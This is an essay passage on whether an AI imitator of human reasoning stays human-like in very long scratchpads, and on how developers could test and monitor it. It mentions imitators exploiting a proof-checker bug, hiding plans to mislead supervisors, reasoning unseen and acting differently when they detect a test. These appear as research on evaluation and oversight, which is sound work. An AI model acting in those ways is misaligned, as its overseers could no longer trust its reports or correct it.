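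People can judge a photo of a dog in a second, but to judge a scratchpad at token 900,000 they would first have to read for 45 hours. They would also be guessing how a person thinks after five months of unbroken writing. Most people have some experience of long projects, though, so their guesses are probably better than a network's.

### Cutting the work into stints

Another approach is to keep each piece of work short enough for a person to do and to read. The developer divides the job into stints. Each stint starts from written notes and ends with notes for the next.

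Suppose L is 100,000 tokens. Each stint could start from 10,000 tokens of notes, do 80,000 tokens of work, and write 10,000 tokens of new notes. Thirteen stints would cover a million tokens of work, and the imitator would never predict from a context longer than its human demonstrations. A supervisor could read one whole stint in five hours, or the notes from all thirteen in six and a half hours.

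Short stints also make demonstrations easier to collect. In the five months a person needs to produce one record of a million tokens, they could produce about a hundred one-day records. In an exchange published by MIRI, Eliezer Yudkowsky says that Christiano limited the imitated workers in his scheme to a single day because nobody could collect enough examples if each person had to work for a month. Christiano's plan was to have many of these imitated workers cooperate, train a new system to imitate the whole group, and repeat the process.

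Ought tried something close to this with people. Its *Progress update* (2018) introduces Relay, a short exploratory project to see how people divide up a problem when the software doesn't impose a structure. Ben Goldhaber and Owain Evans report the results in *Solving Math Problems by Relay*. Between September and November 2018, 103 programmers volunteered to work on problems from Project Euler, a website of mathematical puzzles that require some code. Each player had ten minutes with a shared document and code editor before somebody new took over. Goldhaber and Evans estimated that one player alone would need 20 to 90 minutes per problem.

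The players started 40 problems and solved four. They worked for 48 hours in total, or an average of 72 minutes per problem, so many of the relays may have stopped too early. Another relay got an answer that was wrong by only 0.00000001. Goldhaber and Evans did not run a careful comparison with people working alone, and they point out that the players were new to this way of working. Goldhaber later said that the experiment settled little about the larger question, because the problems, the teams or the software could each have caused the difficulty.

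The individual relays are more informative than the totals. The longest had 41 players, who spent nearly seven hours on a problem without solving it. One line of their code set a digit incorrectly, and the mistake remained at the end because no player could find it in their ten minutes.

One player recalled opening ten-page documents that took the whole turn to read. That player made the most progress when an earlier player had left a clear next step that didn't require understanding the rest of the problem, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers. Some players used their turns to tidy the notes, and others marked which parts a newcomer could ignore.

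Stints can be much longer than ten minutes. In a two-week stint, reading ten pages of notes takes up very little of the time, which leaves plenty to look for a bad line of code. Relay's results are therefore better evidence about very short stints than about stints in general. But longer jobs also produce longer notes and mistakes that are harder to find, and a relay fails if these grow faster than the stints do.

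In the MIRI exchange, Yudkowsky objects that a relay of good people might not do good things. He imagines workers who each exist for one day, know only arithmetic in the morning, and can learn algebra by evening. If a long chain of them invented an advanced method for training neural networks, he thinks they would have to be following the steps of a program none of them understood. Their good intentions could not affect the result, because people can apply their values only to things they understand.

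Christiano answered that he didn't assume a system made of good parts must be good. He thought harmful aims came from particular kinds of optimisation, so he would start with workers that don't do those kinds and combine them in ways that don't introduce them. He thought the remaining disagreement was about how far people can break thinking into parts, and he wanted to settle it with experiments on simple tasks.

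His answer may be right, but it differs from the original argument for imitation, which rests on what people do. A defender of stints has to rely on what long relays of people do when no member sees the whole. The historical record of such relays is less reassuring, because many people have done ordinary office work for organisations that did terrible things.

### Notes unlike any that people have used

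Short stints also don't remove the distribution shift, because no person has ever begun a day's work from notes like those at the start of the fiftieth stint. The notes are only 10,000 tokens long, but they summarise almost four million tokens of work. They may depend on concepts the imitator invented, its own shorthand, and conclusions nobody has checked.

By the chain rule, the divergence between an imitator's relay and a human relay is the sum of the divergences of the individual stints. The term for the fiftieth stint is an average over the notes that 49 human stints would have produced. If the longest human relay on record has ten stints, nobody has data for the eleventh term or any later one, just as nobody has data for the tokens after L.

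A developer can respond by training people on such notes. The imitator does 49 stints, and a person takes its notes and does the fiftieth. Reading the notes takes half an hour, and doing the stint takes just under two working weeks at the pace MIRI expected of its authors. The developer adds the person's work to the training data, trains a new imitator and repeats the process. This is DAgger with a whole stint as the step, and it avoids most of the reading that makes ordinary DAgger so expensive. (The same hand-off can also serve as a test of whether people and imitators do similar things with the same notes.)

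This remedy seems the most practical, but it extends the human data only as far as the notes people have worked from. The imitator will later work on new problems, and someone trained on its notes from the 50th stint may find those from the 500th as strange as an ordinary reader found the earlier ones. The developer can keep collecting data from later stints, but there will always be still later ones that the data don't cover.

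People may also respond badly to the notes. If the notes say that an earlier stint ruled out some danger, a newcomer will probably believe them, because checking would mean reading the earlier stint. An imitator trained on this behaviour also learns to trust its notes. A worry from the discussion under *Just Imitate Humans?* also applies here, namely that people aren't safe in extreme or unusual circumstances.

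The developer could tell the people being imitated to stop and say so whenever they can't follow the notes. An imitator that learned this habit would stop in the same places. That would limit what it could achieve, but stopping is a much better failure than continuing with a plan that nobody understands. This works only if people can tell when they don't understand the notes, and misleading notes may seem clear.

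### What a machine can check

In mathematics, a computer can check the result without anybody reading the scratchpad. In Lean, a small core program called the kernel checks the proof. Hindustan Times explains that programmers have written versions of the kernel in several languages, so that a bug in one is unlikely to appear in the others. Levent Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that, by his account, no person could have checked by reading. The next day, the non-profit that develops Lean said it had run all 17 million lines through the checker and had full confidence in the proof.

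Lean checks only that the proof establishes the statement as written in code. People still have to check that the statement means what they think it means. If one scratchpad read like a mathematician's diary and another was full of phrases like "disclaim marinade", but both ended in the same Lean file, Lean would accept both. A faithful imitation of a mathematician's notebook would fail the check on nearly every page, because real notebooks are full of guesses and mistakes.

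The Navier–Stokes manuscript shows that a proof can be correct and still be very hard to understand. Mathematicians accept the proof because its Lean version passed the check, but James Maynard of Oxford told NPR that it had been very difficult to get any human understanding out of it. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University said the paper "is not written for humans" and complained that it doesn't distinguish the important parts from the routine ones.

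But people in a hurry also write badly, and OpenAI was in a hurry to publish, so the bad writing isn't evidence that the reasoning behind the paper was inhuman. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University called the manuscript terribly written, but admitted that his own preliminary results, which were also rushed out and relied heavily on AI, were not very well written either. Gómez-Serrano expects the proof to be useful to the field after serious rewriting.

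A developer who only wants a theorem proved may not need human-like reasoning. They can keep the proof that Lean has checked and throw the scratchpad away. This is a good way to use a system whose reasoning nobody trusts, provided the check covers everything that matters about the output.

For most other work, checking the output isn't enough. Yudkowsky gives the example of a program that solves a Rubik's Cube but also manipulates the computer's memory to send out mobile phone signals. Testing whether the program solves the cube is easy, but testing that it does nothing else is much harder. He saw exact imitation as a way around this problem, because an exact copy of a trustworthy person would have no more reason than that person to hide something in the program.

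Christiano agreed that perfect imitation would solve the problem but didn't think perfect imitation was plausible. He hoped to have a smarter system oversee the imitator, with access to the imitator's internal workings as well as its text. For a million-token scratchpad, that overseer would almost certainly have to be another AI, and people would need a reason to trust it that doesn't depend on reading everything it reads.

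## Tests of human-likeness past the longest demonstration

A developer who can't read every scratchpad can still test the imitator that writes them. Five tests would give evidence about premise 3, the claim that the imitator still resembles people past L. Nobody seems to have run any of them on an imitator of human reasoning, although researchers have tried parts of them on other kinds of text.

### Hiding the longest human records

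Suppose L, the length of the longest human demonstration, is 100,000 tokens. A developer could train an imitator only on records of up to 25,000 tokens and have it write 100,000. The imitator would then be writing past the longest record it trained on, but the developer could still compare its output with the longer human records left out of training. Plotting the gap between the imitator's text and the human text against length would show whether anything changes at 25,000 tokens.

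The developer also needs a second imitator, trained on the same amount of text but with records of every length up to 100,000 tokens. Both will drift because each conditions on its own output, but only the first will also be writing past the lengths in its training data. The gap between their curves shows the effect of passing the cap. If premise 3 is true, the curves should stay together, while its critics expect them to separate at some point after 25,000 tokens.

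The nearest published experiment is in *LongWriter* (2024), which trained copies of one model on three sets of examples with different maximum lengths. The longest texts the copies would write were about 600, 900 and 1,800 words, in proportion to the longest examples in each set. The paper measured how much the copies wrote but not how human-like the writing was. The copies had learned to stop roughly where their examples did, so a test of human-likeness past that point would have to block the end-of-text marker. It would also have to train the imitator from scratch, because an existing model has already read long documents.

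It isn't obvious how to measure the gap between very long texts. The imitator's loss on the hidden records is easy to compute, but it scores only one token at a time. In *Repeated Sequences Reveal Gaps between Large Language Models and Natural Language*, Tanaka-Ishii (2026) measured whole texts by how often strings of characters recur and how quickly their variety grows as the strings get longer. She compared 100 stories by GPT-5, averaging about 600,000 characters (very roughly 130,000 tokens), with 100 human books of similar length. The growth exponent averaged 0.485 for GPT-5 and 0.371 for the human books.

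The two groups clearly differ, but human books vary so much that the difference is only about one standard deviation. One story would rarely be enough to tell which group it came from. On an older measure, based on the longest repeated string, GPT-5 scored close to the human average. So a model can pass one test of human-likeness and fail another on the same texts.

These results don't show what a pure imitator would do, because GPT-5 is a chat model and wrote each story in 20 parts. They also don't isolate the effect of length. Of the four models Tanaka-Ishii tested, the newer ones generally had higher exponents, but they also wrote longer stories.

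Even a perfect result would cover only a fourfold increase in length. On the strictest definition of a demonstration, L is about 2,000 tokens, so a million-token scratchpad is 500 times as long. The test also can't show how an imitator handles things that people first do after L, because the hidden records don't contain them.

### Giving a person and the imitator the same notes

In a hand-off test, the imitator works through a long series of stints. At a chosen point, say the fiftieth stint, a person and the imitator each write that stint from the same notes, and judges try to tell which one the person wrote. If premise 3 is right, the judges should do no better at the fiftieth stint than at the first. Byrnes would presumably expect the judges to do much better once the notes are full of new concepts defined in terms of other new concepts.

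The stints have to be equally long at every depth. Small differences add up over a text, so longer texts are easier to identify even if the imitator is equally human-like on every page. In *Frontier models need only one text* (2026), Claude Fable 5.2 named the author of 13.8% of stories under 500 words but 43.3% of those over 4,000. *How Short Is Too Short?* (2026) estimates that one simple detector would need texts of about 1,100 tokens to catch 80% of those written by AI. It also found that a detector's threshold has to be set separately for each length to keep the rate of false alarms constant.

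The imitator must also fool the judges at first, because judges who are already right every time can't improve. Current models might not be able to. The detectors in *SnapJudge* (2026) caught more than 80% of AI-written proofs under 100 words while wrongly flagging one human passage in 1,000. *StoryScope* (2026) told AI stories from human ones with a score of 93.2% using only choices such as plot and the order of events, so hiding a model's style might not be enough.

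Brunet (2026), in *Identity from the Outside*, scores judges by their "distinguishing advantage", which is |2 × accuracy − 1|. It is 0 for guessing and 1 for a judge who is always right or always wrong, since a judge who is always wrong has noticed a real difference and misread it. Brunet warns against treating what a person did as the only correct answer, since the same person might do something else on another try. A hand-off test should therefore have several people continue from the same notes. If two people choose the same next approach only 40% of the time, nobody should expect the imitator to agree with a person more often than that.

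It takes about 200 independent judgements to reliably tell 60% accuracy from guessing. If each stint is a day's work, the human writing at each depth would take 200 days and cost about $95,000 at MIRI's original rate. Reading both versions would take a judge an hour. A large AI company could easily afford this.

Researchers have run much shorter versions of the hand-off test. In the pilot for *RoFT* (2020), people read a text that began as human writing and tried to find the sentence where a machine took over. They chose the exact sentence 15.8% of the time and were about two sentences late on average. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes having different models continue the same real conversations, with personal details removed. A hand-off test would also require people to continue those conversations.

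Turing tests, in which a judge talks to a person or a machine and decides which it is, are also very short. *Inverse Turing Bench* (2026) describes one with 284 participants and five-minute rounds. According to *Who are you?* (2026), judges took GPT-4.5 for the human in 73% of games when it was instructed to play a particular character. In a version with two-minute chats and over 1.5 million players, people were right 68% of the time. Temtsin, Kaber and Proudfoot set no time limit in *A Rigorous Turing Test* (2025), and only one participant mistook GPT-4 for a person. The extra time may have helped, but the model was older and the rules were different.

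Longer text isn't always easier to judge. In *The Collective Turing Test* (2025), people's accuracy in judging online discussions rose with length up to a point but was close to chance by 16 posts, perhaps because they lost focus. If 16 posts are too many, a judge who reads 900,000 tokens and notices nothing wrong provides very little evidence that the text is human-like.

Brunet knew of no study in which judges had interacted with an AI copy of a person for weeks or months, and proposed tests lasting from ten minutes to six months. *The Autonomous Agency Scale* (2026) proposes a "Longitudinal Turing Test" of similar length. Neither has been run yet. The Longitudinal Turing Test would check whether a system stays consistent with its own earlier behaviour, but an imitator could be consistent without being much like a person.

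A hand-off test is weak evidence about an imitator's motives. Judges might spot the imitator by a harmless habit, such as overusing a word, and miss a plan to mislead its supervisors. The test also covers only one stint at a time. If the imitator favours a certain kind of idea slightly more often than people do, judges may never notice, but after 50 stints it could be working on something no person would have reached.

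### Paying for longer human records

A developer could also increase L by having people write longer records. Before they do, the developer freezes an imitator trained on the old records and writes down what it predicts people will do at greater lengths, such as how many will give up and how often they will start again. The developer then checks these predictions against the new records. If the imitator trains on the new records first, this is no longer a test of premise 3.

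If premise 3 is true, the frozen imitator should be about as accurate on the new stretch as on the old one. A critic would expect it to miss anything people start doing only after the old records end, most obviously giving up.

Twenty records of a million tokens each would cost $1 million at MIRI's original rate, and twenty people working at the same time could finish them in about five months. Twenty records are enough to learn about common behaviour, but if none of the twenty people does a certain thing, up to one person in seven might still do it. The Visible Thoughts Project, which closed in 2024, is the closest anyone has come to running this test. If a new project succeeded, L would be a million tokens, and the same dispute would arise over scratchpads of ten million tokens.

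### Checking the traits that matter for safety

The safety argument depends mainly on the imitator keeping the human traits that prevent catastrophes. A developer can test for these traits by creating situations that call for them at 10,000, 100,000 and a million tokens into the scratchpad. For example, the imitator might discover that the program checking its proofs has a bug that makes it accept a false proof. The developer counts how often the imitator reports the bug and how often it exploits it. People can take the same test at lengths up to L.

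A defender of imitation expects these rates to stay about the same at every depth, while a critic expects some to change, probably starting with those for limits such as giving up.

OpenAI already runs checks like this on its reward-trained models. For instance, it tests whether agents get around explicit prohibitions or hide that they couldn't finish a task, and it is working to extend these tests to longer interactions. In one of its studies, models that reason a lot about what a test is meant to detect respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests, the opposite of what OpenAI had expected. With an imitator, a suspiciously convenient bug at token 900,000 might indicate that the text is a test, and the imitator would then predict what a person does when being tested.

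The developer should look at what the imitator does as well as what it writes. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Nobody knows how far this applies to pure imitators, but an imitator could also have thoughts that it doesn't write in its scratchpad.

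### How many runs it takes to rule out a rare failure

If an imitator fails with probability p in each run, the chance of no failures in n independent runs is (1 − p)^n. This falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, so if n runs contain no failures, the developer can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 3/n.

The developer needs 30,000 runs without a failure to show that the failure rate is below one in 10,000. At a million tokens each, that is 30 billion tokens, less than a quarter of what OpenAI's agents wrote in 88 hours on the Navier–Stokes problem. A large developer could produce that much text, but reading it would take one person 750 working years. An AI monitor would have to do most of the reading, and if it misses half of all failures, the developer needs twice as many runs.

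There are no human runs as long as the imitator's to compare with. Collecting 30,000 human records of a million tokens each would take about 12,500 person-years and cost $1.5 billion. The developer could therefore show that the imitator fails in fewer than one run in 10,000, but not whether people would fail more or less often. If the failure is a catastrophe, the comparison hardly matters. But a developer who relies on the measured failure rate is trusting the tests and no longer needs the argument from imitation.

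For a one-in-a-billion limit, the developer would need three quadrillion tokens, which a swarm like OpenAI's would take about 230 years to generate. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, describe a way to estimate small probabilities with less computation. Their method periodically uses the model's internal values to pick out partly written texts that look more likely to end in the failure, and shifts computation towards them. If one scratchpad in 100 starts to hide mistakes, one in 100 of those goes on to falsify results, and one in 100 of those ends in something much worse, the worst outcome has a probability of one in a million. A developer could estimate the probability of each step from a few thousand continuations instead of waiting for the whole sequence to happen by chance.

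This works only if warning signs precede the failure. If an imitator has the same tiny chance of switching to inhuman behaviour at every token, no partly written text looks more dangerous than any other.

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) measures how much worse the worst cases get as a sample grows, then projects that trend to a larger sample, for example from 1,000 requests to 100,000. The forecasts were accurate for several kinds of bad behaviour, though they could depend on which requests were in the sample. They also assume that the trend continues in the larger sample. Even a very large number of runs on one set of problems doesn't show an upper limit on the failure rate for very different problems.

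### A pure imitator beside a reward-trained model

The fifth test compares a pure imitator with a reward-trained copy of the same model. The developer runs the other tests on both models at each scratchpad length. A defender of imitation expects the pure imitator to stay more human-like than the copy as the scratchpads grow, while a critic expects both to become less human-like. No one has yet published this comparison for long scratchpads.

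Blocking the end-of-text marker for both models makes their texts equally long, but it interferes more with the imitator, which would usually stop sooner. The developer could check how much this matters on shorter texts, where some people also keep writing. The original model's training data should also contain as little AI writing as possible.

This test can show whether reward training makes long reasoning stranger, but past L it can't show whether either model reasons like a person, because both could move away from people while staying similar to each other.

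### Why a failure proves more than a success

One clear failure can show that an imitator's scratchpads, taken as whole texts, aren't human-like. If people would write a certain kind of text less than once in a billion attempts, and an imitator writes it once in 1,000 runs, its scratchpads don't have the same distribution as people's, however many other tests it passes. The text has to be extremely unlikely to come from a person, because people also write strange things. A failure applies only to the imitator tested and doesn't show that it is dangerous.

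Tests can't confirm human-likeness past the longest human demonstration (length L) in the way they can up to that length. Anyone who trusts an imitator at ten times L because it passed every test up to L is extrapolating.

A developer could repeat the hidden-records test with caps of 1,000, 5,000 and 25,000 tokens. If every imitator stayed human-like up to four times its cap, the developer could reasonably expect an imitator with a cap of 100,000 to stay human-like up to about 400,000. Expecting the same at ten million tokens would be much less reasonable, because the imitator may meet things there that none of the smaller tests contained.

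People trust an extrapolation much more when they know why the trend holds, as they do for addition. If a developer found a mechanism inside the imitator that keeps it human-like and works the same way at any length, that would justify more confidence than any graph could.

### Looking for a mechanism that doesn't depend on length

Interpretability researchers have found such mechanisms inside small models. *Beyond the Training Horizon* (2026) examines a transformer that runs the same layers repeatedly to follow a chain of facts. At each pass, its attention moves forward by one token. The longest chain in training had 12 steps, but on chains of 15 the attention kept moving the same way, and the researchers could still recover the right intermediate answers from the model's internal values.

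Other mechanisms stop working beyond the lengths seen in training. The model in *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy* (2026) copied text partly using a shortcut tied to positions it had seen in training, and its attention pattern broke up past those positions. A small model in *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) was right 99.99% of the time when its training covered the lengths in the test, but only about 95% of the time when the test lengths exceeded any in training. A group of neurons tuned to particular positions caused the drop.

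These researchers could also see how their models behaved on longer inputs. For scratchpads past L, a developer would have to predict the behaviour from the model's internals alone. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) tried something close to this. They trained 270 small transformers to judge whether strings of brackets were correct, using examples that fit two rules equally well. One rule requires as many opening as closing brackets, and the other also requires the brackets to be properly nested. The training examples included no strings like "))((", which satisfies the first rule but not the second.

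Models whose attention patterns tracked the nesting on ordinary strings usually applied the nesting rule to the new strings too, so the patterns predicted behaviour on unfamiliar data. But a quarter of the attention units of one common type reversed their preference on the new strings. Switching off the attention patterns in models with units of this type made them follow the nesting rule more closely, so the patterns were not causing the models to follow it.

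More worryingly, a few models based their answers for the new strings on the first bracket alone. They can't have used this rule on ordinary strings, or they would have got many of them wrong. Li and colleagues suspect that the rule was left over from early training and that the models had learned to suppress it only on familiar data. An imitator could contain a similar rule that has no visible effect before L but controls its output afterwards.

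Li and colleagues also had to see what many models did with the new strings to learn which patterns predicted which rule. A developer can let many imitators write past L, but can't label the results as human-like or not without human records for comparison.

For simple tasks, theory can sometimes replace this kind of evidence. *Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization* (2026) gives a procedure for deciding which of a class of simple formal languages transformers will handle at greater lengths, and experiments matched its predictions. *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (2026) turns some small transformers into short, readable programs. The paper says a whole language model is unlikely to have such a program, because its training data are too varied, but that it might contain small ones for particular tasks. No one has such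 a procedure or program for reasoning like a person.

Researchers have made partial progress in understanding large models. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the AI company Goodfire argued that neural networks are much easier to understand than researchers had believed. According to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, he estimates that about 70% of the neurons in a sample from GPT-2 XL have one main meaning, whereas in 2023 he could interpret only 1.7% of that model's neurons. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind doubts that anyone can guarantee a complete picture, because a neuron with a clear meaning might do something quite different in combination with others.

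A developer would need a nearly complete understanding of how the imitator works. Suppose they found the part of the network that detects stalled work and makes the imitator more likely to give up. If that part depended on the last few pages and not on position, there would be some reason to expect it to keep working at a million tokens. But the developer would also have to show that nothing else in the network overrides it at that length, and no current method can do that for a large model.

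The leading teams have moved away from trying to explain whole networks. Google DeepMind's team described the change in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* in December 2025. A year later, Lindsey described a similar shift at Anthropic, towards work that could improve safety within about 18 months, such as monitoring a model's internal activity for misbehaviour that doesn't appear in its text. Such monitoring could help catch an imitator going wrong at token 900,000, but it wouldn't give a reason to expect beforehand that the imitator will stay human-like.
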